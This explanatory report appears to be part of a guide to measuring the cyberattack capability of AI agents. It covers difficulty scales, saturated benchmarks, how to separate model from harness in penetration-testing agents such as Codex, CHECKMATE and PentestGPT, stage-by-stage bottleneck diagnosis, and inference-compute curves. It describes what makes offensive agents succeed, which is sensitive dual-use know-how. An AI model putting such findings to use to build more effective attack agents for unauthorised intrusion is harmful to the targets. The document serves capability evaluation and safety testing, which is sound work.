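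### Difficulty and human completion times

A tester who wants tasks just beyond the best model needs to estimate their difficulty before running them. Human completion time is one common measure. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI got over a third of the completion times for its narrow suite by timing experts, and the rest from experts' estimates. AISI warns that the estimates could be too high or too low, and that other experts might be faster or slower than the ones it timed.

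The way testers collect the times can also bias them. The first team to solve a competition puzzle may be the fastest of hundreds, so its time understates how long a typical expert would need. If a tester hires experts instead, some may give up. Suppose three of five finish in 6, 8 and 10 hours, and the other two stop without an answer after 12. The average of the three successes is 8 hours, but the median for all five is 10, because the two who stopped would have needed more than 12 hours.

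Irregular also rates difficulty by human skill. In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, the authors of a scenario give each step a score, usually from 0 to 10, for each of five skills: research, finding flaws, writing exploits, deceiving people and staying hidden. If the skill scores are *c₁* to *cₙ*, the score for the step is

step score = ln [ Σ e^(*cᵢ*) − (n − 1) ]

A step's score depends mostly on the hardest skill it requires. For example, a step rated 3.0 for writing exploits and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2. The same formula combines the step scores into a total, and the authors then add up to two points for planning the whole operation. A chain of 32 steps, each scored 3.0, would total 6.4 before those points. That is near the top of the Medium band, which ends at 6.9, although each step alone would fall in the Easy band, which ends at 3.9.

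Irregular acknowledges that the scale is subjective, and uses written guidelines for each score and a review by colleagues to reduce the problem. AISI finds that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, so testers should check any human ranking of the tasks against the models' results.

### AISI's narrow task suite

AISI's narrow suite tests skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and attacking web applications, using self-contained tasks. The longest task takes a human expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI has few human timings for those six, so the suite's measurements are least certain on the longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models.

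By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six long tasks in every attempt, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth when AISI removed the cap. AISI uses the suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. It can no longer do so without the cap, because the best models succeed too often.

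Tightening the budget brings the scores back down and allows comparison with earlier models tested under the same cap, but the cap then causes some of the failures. AISI needs longer tasks to find out how well the models do on harder work. More tasks of two or three hours would improve the estimates for weaker models but not for the strongest.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

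| Model | When AISI reported the result | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April 2026 | 2 of 10 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given | 0 of 10 |
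| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the April results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives the first figure for GPT-5.5, and AISI published the later ones in May. The zeros on Cooling Tower for models other than Mythos Preview come from Epoch AI.

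Step counts are more informative than completion counts. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones but got halfway through on average, and a pass/fail score would rank it level with a model that could not complete the first step. The first version of Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in ten attempts. Its three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the seven failed runs still averaged about 18 of the 32 steps, more than half of the network.

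Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. For three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%, so GPT-5.5's change from two to three could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six is also weak evidence of improvement. If both versions had the same true rate and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time. The newer version's completions of Cooling Tower are firmer evidence of a new ability, because no model had finished that range before.

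Comparisons with older models need extra care because AISI did not test all the models equally. It ran Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview ten times each with up to 100 million tokens. It ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 only five times at that budget, and stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens. The lower cap probably made little difference for GPT-4o, since Epoch AI notes that the model had stopped making progress well before that point.

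Cooling Tower also shows that a model can fail an attack chain before reaching the skill the chain was built to test. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. To test the industrial steps, a tester could start some runs beyond the office network and report them separately from the full attack.

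### FrontierCyber

Irregular built FrontierCyber because models were solving so much of the older tests. It contains 226 challenges on real products, such as phones, databases and image-processing software, with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, every run of a challenge starts from the same configuration, so models can be compared even when they take different routes. Some challenges use an old version of a product with a published flaw, so a success does not always involve a zero-day.

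Irregular can only predict how hard each challenge is. It bases its predictions partly on how closely researchers have already examined the software, what protections it has, and how many flaws an attacker would probably need to combine. Afterwards, its analysts compare the predictions with what the models achieved.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
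| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Sol's results hardly differed between the predicted difficulty bands below Elite. The bands therefore don't yet work as steps of increasing difficulty for models, and Irregular advises reading results across the whole suite. The increase from 34 to 86 doesn't depend on the predictions, so it is the more reliable result.

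Astra solved 38% of the challenges, which is only a minimum for what an attacker could achieve on this suite. Some of the 140 it left unsolved may be impossible. A challenge's configuration also affects what a success means. In one challenge, Astra found a flaw in a browser's code engine and ran its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. Against an ordinary browser, Astra would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

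Using real products keeps the test current, but the test's difficulty changes over time. When a vendor publishes a flaw, a challenge that once required discovery may now require only a known technique, and when the vendor releases a patch, the challenge may become impossible. Irregular therefore records dated snapshots of the suite. Even on the same snapshot, it does not consider a June run of one model comparable to a September run of another, because information published in between may have made the challenges easier.

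### How saturation looks in the data

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Two models can therefore look almost equal on a saturated test and far apart on another.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Room above Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges: network attacks | 94% | 100% | None |
| Atomic Challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | None |
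| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | None |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 41 points |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | Up to 61 points |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% | Up to 62 points |

The Atomic Challenges are Irregular's short private tasks. Sol already scored 94% on the network attack tasks, so Astra could have beaten it by at most six points, however much better it was. On CyScenarioBench, where neither model scores near the maximum, the gap is 32 points. A tester with only the first three rows would know that Astra was better but not by how much.

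A flat score indicates saturation only if it is near the maximum. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once, but both models stayed at around 50% on the tasks about evading detection, so those tasks still leave room to measure improvement.

The choice of measure affects how soon a model exhausts a test. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios, leaving only one where a tester could observe a first success. But it averaged 59% across attempts, so the benchmark can still measure substantial gains in reliability.

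Saturated benchmarks have already misled people comparing models. When GPT-5.5 came out, some observers argued that it was as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes this view partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, and partly to results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI then combined about 15 benchmarks, including new ones that are harder to saturate, and estimated that the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, while GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead.

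### Tiers that no model has solved

Models now succeed at several groups of tasks that were once too hard for all of them. The best models' average on Irregular's hard Atomic tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better harnesses and tools as well as better models. No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved them in 73% of attempts. A newer version of the same model was the first to complete Cooling Tower, about a month after AISI had reported it unsolved.

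Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* described the company's scenario suite, apparently the one it later named CyScenarioBench, as "fully unsolved". Epoch AI lists published CyScenarioBench scores of 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, 16.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview, and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Astra later scored 59%.

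Testers have repeatedly seen scores of zero rise within months. Astra's zero on the Elite challenges shows the limit of one model at one date, and a later model or a better harness could score above zero.

Testers can make such a zero more informative by including more tasks in the top tier. If an agent fails all of five tasks drawn at random from a larger pool, it may still be able to solve up to about 45% of the pool, at 95% confidence. Failing all of 50 would lower that limit to about 6%.

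## Building the baseline agent and separating model from harness

An agent's score depends on both its model and its harness, so a tester needs a way to tell how much of the score comes from the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example from software engineering. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the two to four points that papers often report as a meaningful advance between models.

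To find out what one part of an agent contributes, a tester has to change only that part and keep the targets, scoring rule, budget, tools and number of attempts the same. Testers can compare two models by running both in the same harness, or two harnesses by running the same model in each. If a developer launches a new model and a new harness together, testers cannot tell from the score which of the two helped.

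### When model and harness depend on each other

Even a clean comparison measures a component only in combination with the others. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, started from Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, the strongest existing agent in their tests. In one variant they replaced Claude Code with another harness, OpenInterpreter, and in the other they kept Claude Code but replaced the model with OpenAI's o4-mini. Neither variant confirmed an exploitable weakness on any target. Since replacing either the harness or the model was enough to make the agent fail, it makes no sense to divide the score between them.

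Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, found a milder case on 70 web targets, where replacing Google's Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5 lowered the rate of successful exploits by 4 points in one harness and 13 in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a statistical analysis of agent leaderboards, likewise concludes that rankings of models alone look more reliable than they are when every difference between model-harness pairs is treated as signal.

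A harness can also do so much of the work that a test can't distinguish between the models using it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares harnesses by how many decisions they leave to the model. The models tied when the harness handled every critical step. Their results differed when they had to do everything themselves, but the weakest models sometimes failed at clerical work such as writing out the final records, which hid whether they had made the right decisions. Testers who want to compare models should therefore use a harness that leaves the important decisions to the model. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, they should use whichever harness scores highest. The report should state which purpose the harness served.

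### A plain coding agent first

The natural starting point is a general coding agent with its default settings, which can read files, write scripts, run them and revise them based on the output. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) argue that such an agent is a strong control for web targets because much of the work there is programming. A short script can send requests, try many inputs in a loop and search the replies for a pattern. Beating a chatbot that can only write text would prove little, because the chatbot is a much weaker baseline.

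The work then goes in this order:

1. Fix the model version, targets, tools, budget and scoring rule, and run the plain agent on every target several times. The spread between runs shows how much the score varies by luck.
2. Add one specialised part, such as a planner, a memory or a library of attack tools, and repeat the same number of runs.
3. Keep the part only if the agent now solves more targets than luck would explain, or solves as many for less money. Otherwise take it out before trying the next one.
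4. Compare the finished agent with the plain one on fresh targets, because picking parts by their score on one set of targets also picks the ones that happened to be lucky there.

Some additions to an agent help more together than separately, so a tester with two promising additions should run all four combinations. Testing only the plain agent and the version with both additions would not show how much each contributed. *CTIFoundry* (2026) tests all four for an agent that analyses reports about cyber threats. The plain agent scored 0.610. A written procedure for each task raised that to 0.672, purpose-built tools raised it to 0.746, and both together raised it to 0.829. The tools added 0.136 by themselves and 0.157 once the agent had the procedure.

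### Codex, OpenCode and Pi on one model

Dhakal and colleagues ran three plain command-line coding agents, OpenCode, Pi and OpenAI's Codex, on 104 web targets published by the security company XBOW. All three used GPT-5, with a cap of $0.75 per target. The researchers planted a new random flag for every run, so a flag memorised from the internet was useless. They also hid the host computer from the agents. Each agent attempted the full set twice.

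| Agent | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Codex is the strongest plain agent for a single attempt. If the agents were equally good, a first-pass gap as large as its lead over OpenCode would occur about 1.5% of the time, and one as large as its lead over Pi about 2.3%. Codex also cost more than twice as much as either of them under the same cap, because they stopped earlier on targets they were failing. Much of its lead may therefore come from its persistence. Two passes of OpenCode cost about $24 and together solved 67 targets, close to the 70 that Codex solved in one pass for $28.

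The testers then gave Codex extra instructions about security testing. A detailed task prompt lowered its two scores to 64 and 58, and a prompt covering the whole system gave 60 and 68. Both prompts cost 16–18% more than the default. Specialised prompts therefore need the same testing as any other addition, even though they look harmless.

### What was left for architecture to explain

Dhakal and colleagues next compared Codex with two systems designed for penetration testing. MAPTA divides the work between a coordinator, agents that carry out the attack and a validator that requires a working proof. PentestGPT V2, a successor to the tool that Deng and colleagues built, adds 38 specialised tools, a memory, an estimate of each task's difficulty and a search through a tree of possible attacks. For each system, the "architecture residual" is its published score minus plain Codex's average score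 on the closest matching model.

| Specialised system | Model | Published score | Plain Codex, average | Residual | Plain Codex, two passes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

The repeat runs give a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance. Codex's two passes with GPT-5 had different results on 22 targets, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.3 targets (√(22/2)) in the total for one pass. If MAPTA's score comes from a single run that varies as much, its lead of ten targets is about 2.5 standard deviations of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. PentestGPT V2's lead is about 1.5 standard deviations by the same calculation, so chance could explain it.

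Plain Codex matched both systems when it had two attempts at each target, but those two passes cost about $55, while MAPTA's whole run cost $21. MAPTA's design seems to make a single attempt more effective and cheaper, but it doesn't seem to solve many targets that a plain agent never could.

The residual also includes every other difference between the studies. Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun either rival, and they had to repair about 40 of the targets to make them work. They suggest that architecture may help an agent keep track of logins, abandon a poor approach or operate a browser, but a comparison of whole systems cannot show which of these mattered. All their tests used OpenAI models, which may favour Codex, and the targets are public.

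Changing the model made a bigger difference than either architecture. In the same plain Codex harness, the average score rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The spending cap also rose, from $0.75 to $5.00 per target, but that does not explain the whole increase. GPT-5.5 solved 89 targets for $0.75 or less each, more than GPT-5 solved in two passes. The plain agent with GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher than the 91% that PentestGPT V2 reports with Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who compared a new harness only with older published scores could therefore mistake a better model for a better design.

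*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) argues that the best harness for security work is a combination of several, because different harnesses can solve different targets. But Codex, unchanged, also solved different targets from one pass to the next. A fair test would therefore compare running three harnesses once each with running the best of them three times.

### CHECKMATE and classical planning

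Wang and colleagues make a stronger case for specialised design. They found that Claude Code often dropped a promising line of attack halfway, repeated scans and wrote its own scripts where established security tools would have done better. Their system, CHECKMATE, moves planning from the language model to a classical planner, a program that reasons with explicit rules.

Each action in the planner's list has preconditions and effects. For example, identifying a particular web application is an effect of scanning the server and a precondition for trying that application's known exploits. The planner works out which actions are possible, and the language model picks one and carries it out. Classical planners normally require every effect to be specified in advance, but nobody can specify what a scan will find. CHECKMATE therefore uses a language model to turn the output of each action into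 new facts for the planner, and the cycle repeats.

CHECKMATE obtained a user's command line in 88% of its attempts on 120 targets drawn at random from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable software. Wang and colleagues report that it improved on Claude Code's success rate by more than 20%, which could mean percentage points or a relative gain. On 20 targets that both agents could solve, CHECKMATE cost 53% less and took 54% less time. When the testers ran each task three times, CHECKMATE succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on about a quarter of the tasks. In one attack on an old message server, CHECKMATE needed three steps and Claude Code needed 26. Claude Code's first network scans failed only because it ran them without administrator rights, and it switched to slower methods of its own instead of correcting the command.

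Claude Code is the right kind of baseline because it is a strong general agent, and CHECKMATE's gains over it in cost and reliability are large. But CHECKMATE adds both a planner and a library of ready-made actions for specialist tools, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Wang and colleagues partly address this by testing two other versions of Claude Code, one that could search descriptions of more than 14,000 tools and scripts and one that kept a structured plan in a file. CHECKMATE was cheaper and faster than both. However, every agent solved all 20 tasks at least once, so the experiment provides little evidence about which addition lets an agent break into more targets. Testing that would require a version with only the planner and another with only the library, on targets where Claude Code often fails.

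The results also cannot be used to rank coding agents. Codex did badly in this study, rarely getting past basic scanning, but was the best of the three in the other. In this study, Codex ran o4-mini, while Claude Code ran Sonnet 4.5.

### Finding the stage that limits an agent

A failed run shows only where the agent stopped, and the cause may lie earlier. A tester can give the agent a single hint to find which step it is stuck on, or check a whole stage by supplying the correct answer for that stage.

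Yu and colleagues applied this to reconnaissance. Five open-source agents running Gemini 3 Pro each attacked 50 web targets with publicly known flaws. An agent first had to name the flaw. If it named the wrong one, the testers told it the right one and let it attempt the exploit anyway. The headline result is that agents exploited up to 90.0% of targets when given accurate context but identified the flaw in only about half on their own. The two figures come from different conditions, because the agent that reached 90.0% also had a library of exploit templates and the agents that identified about half did not.

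| Agent | Identified, no library | Exploited, no library | Identified, with library | Exploited, with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

Without the library, exploitation was at most 12 points better than identification, and for two agents there was no difference. With the library, exploitation became the weaker stage for four of the five. The figures therefore suggest that both stages were weak until the agents had the library's templates, which helped identification more than exploitation. This conclusion is narrower than the headline. Yu and colleagues concede that the results show a dependence on existing exploits, so the findings may not carry over to unknown flaws.

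In 51 cases without the library, an agent failed to identify the flaw but exploited it once the testers had named it. An end-to-end test would have recorded all 51 as failures, without showing that the agent could exploit the flaw.

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into smaller steps. Standard tools collect information about the target, and the models then have to gather possible weaknesses, filter out the ones that don't apply, decide which to attack, write an exploit and repair it if it fails. The benchmark has 346 tasks in 12 scenarios, with answers written by experts. It is now mainly useful as a record of models up to about 2025, such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7.

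Nine models averaged 0.29 for gathering weaknesses, 0.55 for filtering them, 0.25 for choosing the next attack, 0.26 for writing a working exploit and 0.60 for repairing one. These scores measure different things, so the lowest does not identify the bottleneck. Gathering is scored by overlap with the experts' list, choosing an attack by agreement with the experts' priorities, and writing exploits by the share that worked.

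Yang and colleagues got a better answer from a second experiment. They connected the stages into a fixed pipeline running GPT-4o, which completed 31% of its attempts from start to finish. They then replaced the model's output with the experts' answers, one stage after another.

| Stages with the experts' answers | End-to-end success |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Gathering weaknesses | 50% |
| Gathering and filtering | 53% |
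| Gathering, filtering and choosing the attack | 67% |

Replacing the steps of gathering weaknesses and choosing the attack made the largest differences. The remaining failures, a third of all attempts, occurred while the model was writing or repairing exploits. The exact gains are uncertain, because the paper's counts of fully and partly solved scenarios imply at least 56%, 58% and 72% for the last three rows. The gains also depend on the order in which the steps were replaced, since correct filtering might have helped more if the list of weaknesses had still been full of errors.

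The models often chose attacks badly because they judged each weakness separately and overlooked that one step had to come before another, such as logging in before attacking an administrator-only page. When the testers told them the immediate aim of each step, their score for choosing an attack rose from 0.25 to 0.50. This suggests that the bad choices were more likely due to not knowing the aim than to a lack of technical knowledge.

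### Two generations of PentestGPT

Deng and colleagues had blamed lost context for many of PentestGPT's early failures, so better memory seemed an obvious improvement. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026), a University of Virginia study, tested the idea on two generations of the tool. The older one ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and a person typed in its commands without correcting them. The newer one ran Claude Opus 4.8 and carried out its own commands. Both attacked three public practice machines, Metasploitable 2, Bob and Tr0ll.

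The older system solved Metasploitable 2 in all five attempts but never finished the other two machines. It completed 7 of 14 sub-tasks on Bob, and 9 and 7 of 14 in two attempts on Tr0ll. The newer system solved every machine in all three of its counted attempts. The count excludes runs that the provider refused or interrupted.

This comparison cannot show why the newer system did better, because the model, harness, degree of autonomy and memory all changed together. All three machines also have public walkthroughs, so contamination could have helped either model. The results also do not show how far open-weight models lag behind commercial ones, since Lovelace and colleagues ran the open-weight model only in the weaker harness.

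The memory experiment was better controlled, because it switched only one feature on and off within each system. This feature kept notes of what the agent had explored and made them available when it chose its next step. It did not raise either system's success rate. In the older system, which the testers tried only on Metasploitable 2, it nearly tripled the average reasoning time per cycle, from 99 to 287 seconds. In the newer one, the average number of decisions on Tr0ll fell from 9.0 to 6.3. That drop could be luck, because there were only three runs per condition and identical runs varied widely, costing from $1.84 to $10.28 on Bob.

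Memory may still be useful despite these results. The newer system had solved every machine without the notes, so the notes could not raise its success rate. It also never repeated a search with the same objective, so it showed no sign of the forgetting that the notes were meant to prevent. An experiment on memory needs tasks long enough for the agent to lose track of its earlier findings.

The older system's failed runs looked more like failures of planning than of memory. On Bob, the agent could already run commands, but it spent about six cycles on variations of one way to gain administrator rights and never found the passwords that would have worked. In one attempt on Tr0ll, it found a file whose name was the password, tried the file's contents instead and then guessed passwords for about ten cycles. The other attempt on Tr0ll does show some forgetting, because the agent repeated earlier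 analysis. It later recovered the address it needed, but got stuck because it mistook a web address for a location in memory.

Lovelace and colleagues also ran the newer system three times on a longer target called Enigma, using Claude Opus 5 without the extra notes. The system never gained a foothold. Each run used up its 60 decisions on 56 to 59 tasks, nearly all of which explored or tested the same two services in ever smaller pieces. Two runs recorded no exploitation attempts, and the third recorded four.

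The agent had retained its findings, so poor planning is a reasonable diagnosis, but the harness may have caused it as much as the model did. The harness splits the work into small typed tasks and lets the model propose only one new task at a time. While setting up the experiment, the testers had already found that the harness wrongly rejected tasks containing instructions such as "do not read the flag", because its check ignored the word "not". Running Opus 5 on Enigma in a plain coding agent would help show whether the model or the harness was responsible.

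### How long a bottleneck lasts

In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models in the same general-purpose harness. Their 300 targets combine 30 known flaws with different sets of secure services, and the agent receives only an IP address. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. For the strongest models, Luo and colleagues attribute most failures to inadequate tools and poor use of them rather than weak reasoning. The Virginia study found a different weakness, but the two findings do not contradict each other, because the agents and targets were different and a tool missing from one harness may be present in another.

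Improving one stage can also move the bottleneck to another stage that hasn't got worse. Suppose an agent identifies the flaw on 50% of targets and exploits 80% of the flaws it identifies, so it breaks into 40% of targets. Perfect identification would double that to 80%, while perfect exploitation would raise it only to 50%. If a new scanning tool then raises identification to 90%, the agent breaks into 72% of targets. Perfect identification would now add 8 percentage points and perfect exploitation 18, so exploitation has become the bottleneck.

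Harnesses go out of date for the same reason. *PentestEval* found GPT-4o poor at choosing its next attack, and CHECKMATE's planner makes up for Sonnet 4.5's tendency to abandon its plans. A newer model may not need the same help, and a rigid planner could keep it from a better route. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows how strongly a harness can affect a model's behaviour. On a benchmark in which agents rerun published research code, Opus 4.6 read 3% of its answers from images of charts in Claude Code and 31% in another harness.

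A diagnosis should therefore name the model, the harness, the targets and the date. When a new model arrives, the tester should run it in the plain agent first, then retest each old addition and remove those that no longer help.

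## Setting the compute budget and reading the curve

After building the agent, the tester has to decide how long it may work. Most tests cap the tokens, turns (cycles of the agent's loop), hours or money an attempt can use. An attempt that reaches the cap counts as a failure, even if the agent was one command away from the flag. Because the score depends on the cap, testers increasingly report a capability curve of success rate against budget.

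### Why a score at one budget is a lower bound

A tester can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, record how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded. If attempt *i* succeeded after *κᵢ* tokens, it counts as a success at every budget from *κᵢ* upwards and as a failure at every smaller one. For *N* attempts, the curve at budget *t* is

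S(t) = (number of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t) / N

Suppose an agent makes four attempts. Three succeed, after 1, 6 and 40 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The success rate is 25% at 2 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would correctly report 50% for that cap, but with more tokens the rate could only stay the same or rise, because flags already captured still count.

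To check whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

A model counts as having plateaued when its current gain is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens. On the range The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because the range was too hard for it, while Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top.

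With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, two successes during the last doubling are enough for a curve to count as still rising. Because this threshold is easy to pass, one such curve would be weak evidence, but all ten curves passed it, which is a clear pattern.

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, reviews ways to report such results (METR, 2026). A single score is fine if the curve flattens at a low budget. If the curve keeps rising, the report should also give the rate at which extra spending raises the score.

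### One long attempt or many short ones

A budget of 100 million tokens allows one long attempt or ten attempts of 10 million each. In a long attempt, the agent has time to explore, notice a mistake and go back. Short attempts give it fresh starts, which help when an early mistake is hard to undo.

The better choice depends on the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would have produced no completions. But if an agent has a 20% chance of solving an easier task within 10 million tokens, ten independent attempts would have about an 89% chance of solving it at least once.

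McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting the largest budget into ten attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line much as they do in security tests, it rose only from 66% to 72%. The ten attempts overtook the single one on TerminalBench only at a total of 5 to 10 million tokens, because each attempt needed enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from fresh starts. The study did not make this comparison on security tasks, so testers should try both approaches on their own targets.

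*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on general tasks. It found that performance stopped improving in long runs, and that many short runs often produced a right answer that the model then failed to pick out. Picking the right answer is less of a problem in security testing, where a captured flag shows which attempt worked. Against a defended network, however, every failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attacker.

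METR also cautions that a long run cut off at 10 million tokens may differ from one in which the agent knew it had only 10 million. An agent expecting a long run might use its first few million tokens on a thorough scan, while one with a smaller budget would go straight for the most likely weakness. Points read from the early part of a long run can therefore understate what the agent would achieve with a small budget. Testers can check this by telling the agent about the smaller cap in a few attempts.

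### The AISI and Irregular study

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study of larger budgets that AISI and Irregular published in March 2026. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both harnesses condensed older parts of the record so that a run could continue after the full record became too long for the model to take in at once.

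Earlier models gained little from long runs because they lost track of their progress or failed to recover from errors. Newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens per attempt therefore brings about the same gain as going from 1 to 2 million, but uses 25 times as many additional tokens.

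The runs were still cheap. AISI's averaged about $10 each at the 50-million-token limit, and none reached $60. Irregular's averaged up to about $20 for most challenges and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. The expense comes from repeating many tasks many times. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. AISI acknowledges its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to measure the success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the harness's effect from the model's, although old and new models ran in the same type of harness and the new ones gained more.

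AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that reduces the number of repeat runs. It stops repeating a task or group of tasks once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing, and continues those that are still uncertain. In trials on public benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and writing, it cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. The reduction may be smaller for long attacks. A rare success can be the most important result of a security test, and stopping early could miss it, so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

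### Where more tokens did not help

The logarithmic pattern does not hold everywhere. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and the score rose by only 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues say it could also be that the models lack the medical knowledge, the grader cannot detect further improvement, or the harness does not suit the task.

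How much a larger budget helps also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks between 1 and 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, going from 16 to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points. Agents had already made most of the available gains before they reached the larger budgets.

### Task length and the tokens it requires

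AISI's later analysis helps to explain why security curves keep rising. For 78 of its own security tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens that any agent used to succeed. The relationship follows a power law:

tokens = c × (human time)ᵇ

Here *c* is a constant and *b* is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, and an hour-long task needs between 18 and 60 times as many as a one-minute task. AISI also gives a looser summary of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Those steps are steeper than the fitted exponent implies, so they are a poor guide for setting a budget.

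Under the power law, the shape of the curve depends partly on the choice of tasks. Suppose a suite has as many tasks lasting one to two hours as lasting two to four, and so on up the scale. Each doubling of the budget then brings roughly the same number of new tasks within reach, so the success rate rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget. Part of the slope therefore reflects how task lengths are distributed in the suite, and the line must flatten when the suite runs out of longer tasks.

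AISI presents the fit as preliminary, with a lot of variation around the line. The fit includes only tasks that some agent solved, so it leaves out the long tasks that needed more tokens than the cap allowed. This would tend to make the exponent look too low.

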